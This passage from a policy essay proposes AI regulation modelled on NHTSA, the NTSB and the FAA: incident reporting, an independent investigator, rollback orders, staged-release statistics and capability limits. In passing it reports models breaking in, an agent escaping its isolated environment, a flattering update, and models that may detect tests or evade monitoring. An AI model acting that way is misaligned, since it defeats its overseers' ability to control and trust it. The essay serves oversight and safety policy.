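AI would need two reporting channels. Companies would have to report serious incidents and near misses, including those during tests and internal use, which existing laws mostly leave out. Employees, users and outside researchers could report voluntarily and in confidence. Bommasani and colleagues recommend legal protection for whistleblowers and a "safe harbor" for outside evaluators, which would keep developers from suing or banning people who test their models in good faith.

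Many trivial reports could hide the important ones, as probably happened when one NHTSA employee had to read about 330 complaints a day. More seriously, a duty to report could discourage companies from looking for failures. Anthropic discovered its models' break-ins by searching its own records, and a company that expected a fine for every discovery would have reason to search less. The law should therefore punish late, false and missing reports, not the failures that companies report promptly. Investigators could also search a random sample of each company's logs for failures it had missed.

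### An independent investigator

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates American aviation accidents. It has been fully independent of the Department of Transportation, which includes the Federal Aviation Administration, since 1975. The board works out what happened and recommends changes, but it can't fine anyone or write rules. The department has to answer its recommendations within 90 days. Manufacturers and airlines help with the investigation because they know the aircraft best, but they don't write the conclusions. Lawyers can't use the board's reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages, which makes it easier for the people involved to speak frankly.

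The board also investigates some road crashes, including the one that killed Joshua Brown in his Tesla in 2016. NHTSA's first investigation found no defect, but in September 2017 the NTSB concluded that Autopilot's design had let Brown stop paying attention for long periods and use the system on a road it wasn't designed for. It recommended that carmakers prevent such use. Tesla didn't follow the recommendation, and the board couldn't require Tesla to. Tesla recalled Autopilot more than six years after the NTSB's finding.

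An AI investigator would depend on good records. Sidhu and colleagues list logs of what an agent did, records of changes to its task or permissions, and documents that show who approved the system and what safeguards it was supposed to have. Companies would have to keep these for a fixed period. The investigator would need access to them even without a company's consent, whereas METR investigated Anthropic's incidents only because Anthropic agreed.

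A government agency might struggle to hire people who understand the most advanced models. The NTSB partly solves this by using manufacturers' experts under its own direction, and an AI board could do the same, while keeping its own staff off cases that involve a recent employer. Good investigations are also not enough by themselves. Stein and colleagues report that transport safety boards sharply reduced deaths, but only in high-income countries. One likely reason is that a finding saves lives only if regulators and companies have the means to act on it.

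### The power to restrict or withdraw a model

A regulator needs powers milder than a ban and faster to use than a lawsuit. It could order a developer to add monitoring, disable one ability, limit access to vetted users, restore an earlier version or suspend internal use. An urgent order could take effect immediately and lapse after 14 days unless a court extended it.

The FAA can ground a type of aircraft without going to court first, but it doesn't always do so in time. After a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in October 2018, the agency estimated that the fault could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed it. The FAA let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. A second one crashed in March 2019, bringing the death toll to 346, and the FAA grounded the aircraft three days later, after China and Europe had done so.

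A mistaken order could also do harm, because hospitals and businesses may depend on the model. This is a reason to prefer rolling back to an earlier version over shutting the model down completely, as long as the earlier version doesn't have the same flaw.

Anthropic's draft of a federal AI bill, which Politico published in October 2026, would give the government much less freedom to act. The Commerce Department would have to ask a judge to block a model (Neely, 2026, *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks*). The threshold, described in *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), is far higher than anything NHTSA has to prove.

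| Action | What the government has to show | When the company has to comply |
|---|---|---|
| NHTSA safety standard | The rule is practicable, objective and necessary for safety | By the rule's deadline, unless a court strikes the rule down |
| NHTSA recall | A significant number of parts fail in normal use, and the failures endanger people | After NHTSA's order, though a company that refuses can make the government prove its case in court |
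| Blocking a model under Anthropic's draft | A foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's controls | After a judge agrees |

NHTSA finds recalls easier than rules because it can point to parts that have already broken. Under Anthropic's draft, the government would have to predict a disaster unlike anything an AI model has yet caused. In 2007, a NHTSA employee proposed investigating airbag failures in two GM models, citing four deaths. Four deaths were ample reason to investigate, but far fewer than 50 deaths or serious injuries.

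The word "imminent" is another obstacle. A model with a 1 percent chance of killing 10 million people would cause 100,000 expected deaths, but a judge could reasonably decide that a disaster that unlikely isn't imminent.

In the draft's favor, Neely argues that a test courts can enforce is far more useful than voluntary principles, and that a high threshold for blocking a model doesn't make smaller harms acceptable. But he warns that companies tend to propose standards they can already meet. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, calls the draft much weaker than the rival FRONTIER Act and argues that the draft could make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent than it is now.

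Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the draft put the company's existing proposals into legal language for a few congressional offices and left out some measures it would like to see in law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes this reply and objects that a company circulating a bill is in effect asking for its contents. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that Anthropic promised to rewrite part of the draft after the protests.

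A better law could require a court's approval for a long ban but let the regulator impose short, narrow restrictions based on the kind of evidence that supports a recall. Repeated failures or one sufficiently serious near miss would be enough, even if nobody had been hurt.

### Standards that lead the industry

NHTSA's recent rules have mostly spread equipment that carmakers were already installing. AI standards could require more, such as monitors that stop an agent before it takes a harmful action, properly sealed environments for dangerous tests, and enough security to prevent theft of a model's weights.

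*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rated 20 ways to monitor, verify or control AI models in use, and found that major providers already had the underlying technology for 15 of them in production. Regulators could require those 15 fairly soon, but the other five would need a technology-forcing rule or more research. The ratings depend on one researcher's judgment, although a second person checked seven of them and agreed exactly on five.

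Courts may be a bigger obstacle than technology. Mashaw and Harfst count eight laws since 1991 in which Congress ordered NHTSA to act but did nothing to protect the resulting rules from court challenges. An AI law should state that laboratory tests and limited trials can be sufficient evidence for a standard. Otherwise courts could make the same circular demand for real-world evidence that they made of the early car rules.

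The law also has to define which models a standard covers. The EU presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. But developers can improve a model's performance after training by letting it reason for longer or try a task many times. In Ansari's hypothetical example, an ability that would normally take 10²⁶ operations of training needs only 10²⁴, a tenth of the EU threshold. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that policymakers be able to replace measures like training compute as well as adjust the thresholds.

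A standard written before most companies comply may turn out to be wrong. NHTSA's first airbag deadline would have put airbags in cars before anyone knew how to make them safe for children. A limited trial before the deadline would reduce this risk, and so would an expiry date after which the regulator has to justify the standard again.

### A worked example of staged release

Suppose a developer first releases a model to 10,000 people, who each make 20 requests a day for 14 days.

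1. The trial covers 10,000 × 20 × 14 = 2.8 million uses.
2. If no serious failure occurs, the rule of three puts the true rate below 3 ÷ 2.8 million, or about 1.07 per million uses, with 95 percent confidence.
3. If reviewers would notice only one serious failure in ten, a clean record tells them no more than 280,000 fully monitored uses would. The limit rises to about 10.7 per million.
4. If 100 million people then used the model at the same rate, they would make 2 billion requests a day. The two limits would allow about 2,100 and 21,000 serious failures a day.

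A clean first trial therefore justifies a somewhat larger trial, not a general release. If each stage has *g* times as many uses as the one before, a clean record is compatible with an average of up to 3*g* serious failures in the next stage, which is 30 if the developer expands tenfold each time and 6 if it doubles. With 14-day stages, expanding from 10,000 users to 100 million would take eight weeks in tenfold steps and about 28 weeks by doubling. Poor detection would raise the possible failures tenfold, to 300 and 60.

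The developer can set a numerical limit for less serious failures. Suppose it agrees with the regulator that 10 failures per million uses are tolerable, which means 28 in the first trial, and that it will stop the release if there are 40. A model that just meets the standard would reach 40 by chance about 2 percent of the time. A model twice as bad would average 56 failures and reach 40 about 99 percent of the time. But if reviewers noticed only one failure in ten, they would see about six of those 56 and allow the release to continue.

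Two teams can search the same logs independently and use the overlap in their findings to estimate how many failures both missed. Suppose one team finds 30 failures and the other finds 20, including 10 that the first team also found. The second team caught a third of the first team's failures, so its 20 are probably about a third of all the failures, which puts the total at about 60. Together the teams found 40, so they probably missed about 20. If both teams tend to overlook the same subtle failures, the true total is higher.

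The first users also have to resemble the later ones, and volunteers are unlikely to include many criminals. Two weeks is too short to reveal the harm of a long emotional attachment to a chatbot.

The developer should file its stopping rule before the trial begins. When OpenAI released an update that made its model flatter users, it gave good test results more weight than its expert testers' unease. A rule agreed in advance could have specified how much that unease should count. An outside evaluator should count the failures, much as independent committees monitor medical trials and can recommend ending them early.

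Even eight weeks would be a long delay if competitors released new models every month. A careful developer could lose customers to a reckless one, so the schedule would work best if it applied to all developers.

### Limits on how capable AI may become

No trial of this kind can rule out a rare but irreversible disaster, so some stopping rules must depend on what a model can do. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, published on November 30, 2026, proposes limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. Developers would have to show that their safeguards are adequate before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved.

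This would put the burden of proof on developers, whereas Anthropic's draft bill would put it on the government. But *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) points out that the proposal doesn't specify the first limit, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. OpenAI wants shared limits so that careful developers don't fall behind. It said it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September after an agent escaped from its isolated environment, and that the pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage.

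OpenAI's preferred measure is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. If a model gave every correct next word a probability of one in eight, its perplexity would be 8. Better models have lower perplexity. Researchers often use its logarithm, called loss, which ranks models in the same order. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argued that developers could compare their models on perplexity, and published the company's own figures even though this might help competitors.

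In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the data and published Anthropic's, but described three problems with using loss as a limit:

1. Loss doesn't measure what a model learns from reinforcement learning. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports that three OpenAI models, GPT-4o, o1 and o3, had nearly the same loss, between 0.902 and 0.904, but scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of a general capability index. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss of about 0.876 and scored only 137. A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3.
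2. A developer could evade the limit at almost no cost by changing how it trains a model, so that the loss looks worse although the model is just as capable.
3. Companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to make models act against people's intentions. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026) reports Anthropic's evidence that flawed training tasks of this kind contributed to recent incidents.

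Some carmakers responded similarly to a narrow measure, strengthening only the side of the car that a crash test covered. Pachocki proposed using loss alongside other measurements, so Kaplan's criticism applies mainly to using it alone. The two companies also measured loss on different text and in different units, so they would need a common test to set a common limit.

A cap on perplexity could still slow AI progress. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates that among reasoning models with public weights, capability at a fixed perplexity rose about half as fast as the capability of the best models. If the same is true of the leading companies' private models, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a cap would at most halve the speed of progress.

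Kaplan would rather track how capable a model is after all its training, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Independent auditors inside the companies would check the figures. These measures could complement a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that companies wait a set number of days before using their most advanced new models for AI research. The wait would extend staged release to internal use.

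### Checking that the remedy worked

OpenAI checked the fix for its misbehaving internal model partly by re-running a small set of tasks that had gone wrong. How much such a check proves depends on how often the model failed before the fix. An unrepaired model that failed 30 percent of the time would pass ten runs in a row only about 3 percent of the time, but one that failed 1 percent of the time would do so 90 percent of the time. In the second case, testers would need about 300 runs without a failure to be 95 percent confident that the rate had fallen.

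The checkers should also vary the tasks, because developers may have trained the model on the original ones. Failure rates in real use are even better evidence, since a model may detect a test and behave differently. Outsiders with their own evidence can help, as Austin's school district did when its cameras showed that Waymo's update hadn't worked.

A model's successor can have the same flaw, so checking a model can be useful even if, as developers may object, they will have replaced it before anyone finishes. The checkers should repeat the tests on each new version.

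### Cost, secrecy and capture by industry

The National Transportation Safety Board has about 400 staff and costs roughly $140 million a year. An agency that investigates AI incidents could start much smaller. A levy on the largest developers could pay for it without letting any of them choose who investigates.

According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic's draft bill would have independent evaluators register with the Commerce Department and report an imminent risk within 72 hours of completing their assessment. Developers could pay the evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the results. A developer could still hire a more lenient evaluator the next time, so it would be safer for the regulator to assign evaluators and pay them from the levy.

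Regulators can also become too close to the companies they oversee. The FAA let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX. A separate investigator helps because it can publicly criticize the regulator, as the NTSB has repeatedly criticized NHTSA over automated driving.

Some secrecy is necessary, because details of an unfixed flaw could help attackers. Software security researchers often give a company about 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it, and an AI investigator could do the same. But officials, not the developer, should decide what to withhold. Stein and colleagues warn that in other industries with complete confidentiality, commercial interests have sometimes conflicted with public safety.

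### Foreign releases and public weights

A national regulator can't make a foreign developer withdraw a model from its home market, but it can set conditions for selling the model locally. Governments could also share their investigations. Under international aviation rules, the country where a plane crashes normally leads the investigation, and the countries that designed and built the plane can take part. A duty to report foreign incidents and fixes, like the one American carmakers have had since the Firestone case, would keep developers from testing models on foreign users without reporting what went wrong.

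Rollback orders do little once a developer has published a model's weights, but Ansari found that controls on the platform hosting the model can still work after someone retrains it. Many people use these models through cloud companies, so a regulator could require the large hosts to report usage, keep logs and block a dangerous version. These measures don't work well against someone who runs the model on private hardware, and Ansari rated no method adequate against a technically advanced government.

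Publishing a model's weights should therefore be the last stage of a release. A developer could first offer the model only through its own servers for several months, under a stricter stopping rule than it would use for a model it could later withdraw. The delay would hinder outside researchers, who can study a model much more thoroughly when they have the weights, but the developer could give some of them early access under contract.

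### What could start within a year

Developers could start three of these institutions in the US without any new law by publishing exposure figures, filing stopping rules with an outside evaluator before each release, and letting independent researchers check their remedies. A university or nonprofit could also open a confidential reporting system for near misses, and companies could promise not to punish employees who use it. These arrangements would help work out definitions and methods, but companies could withdraw from them whenever the results became embarrassing.

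Mandatory reports of near misses, legal protection for the people who file them, and an investigator that can demand records all need legislation. So do binding standards, rollback orders and the levy. The EU needs less new law, because its AI Act already lets the European Commission ask developers to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. The US Congress took about a year and a half to pass the Safety Act after Senator Ribicoff's hearings began, and the first standards for new cars took effect less than two years later. Even at that speed, developers would release several more generations of models before binding AI standards took effect.
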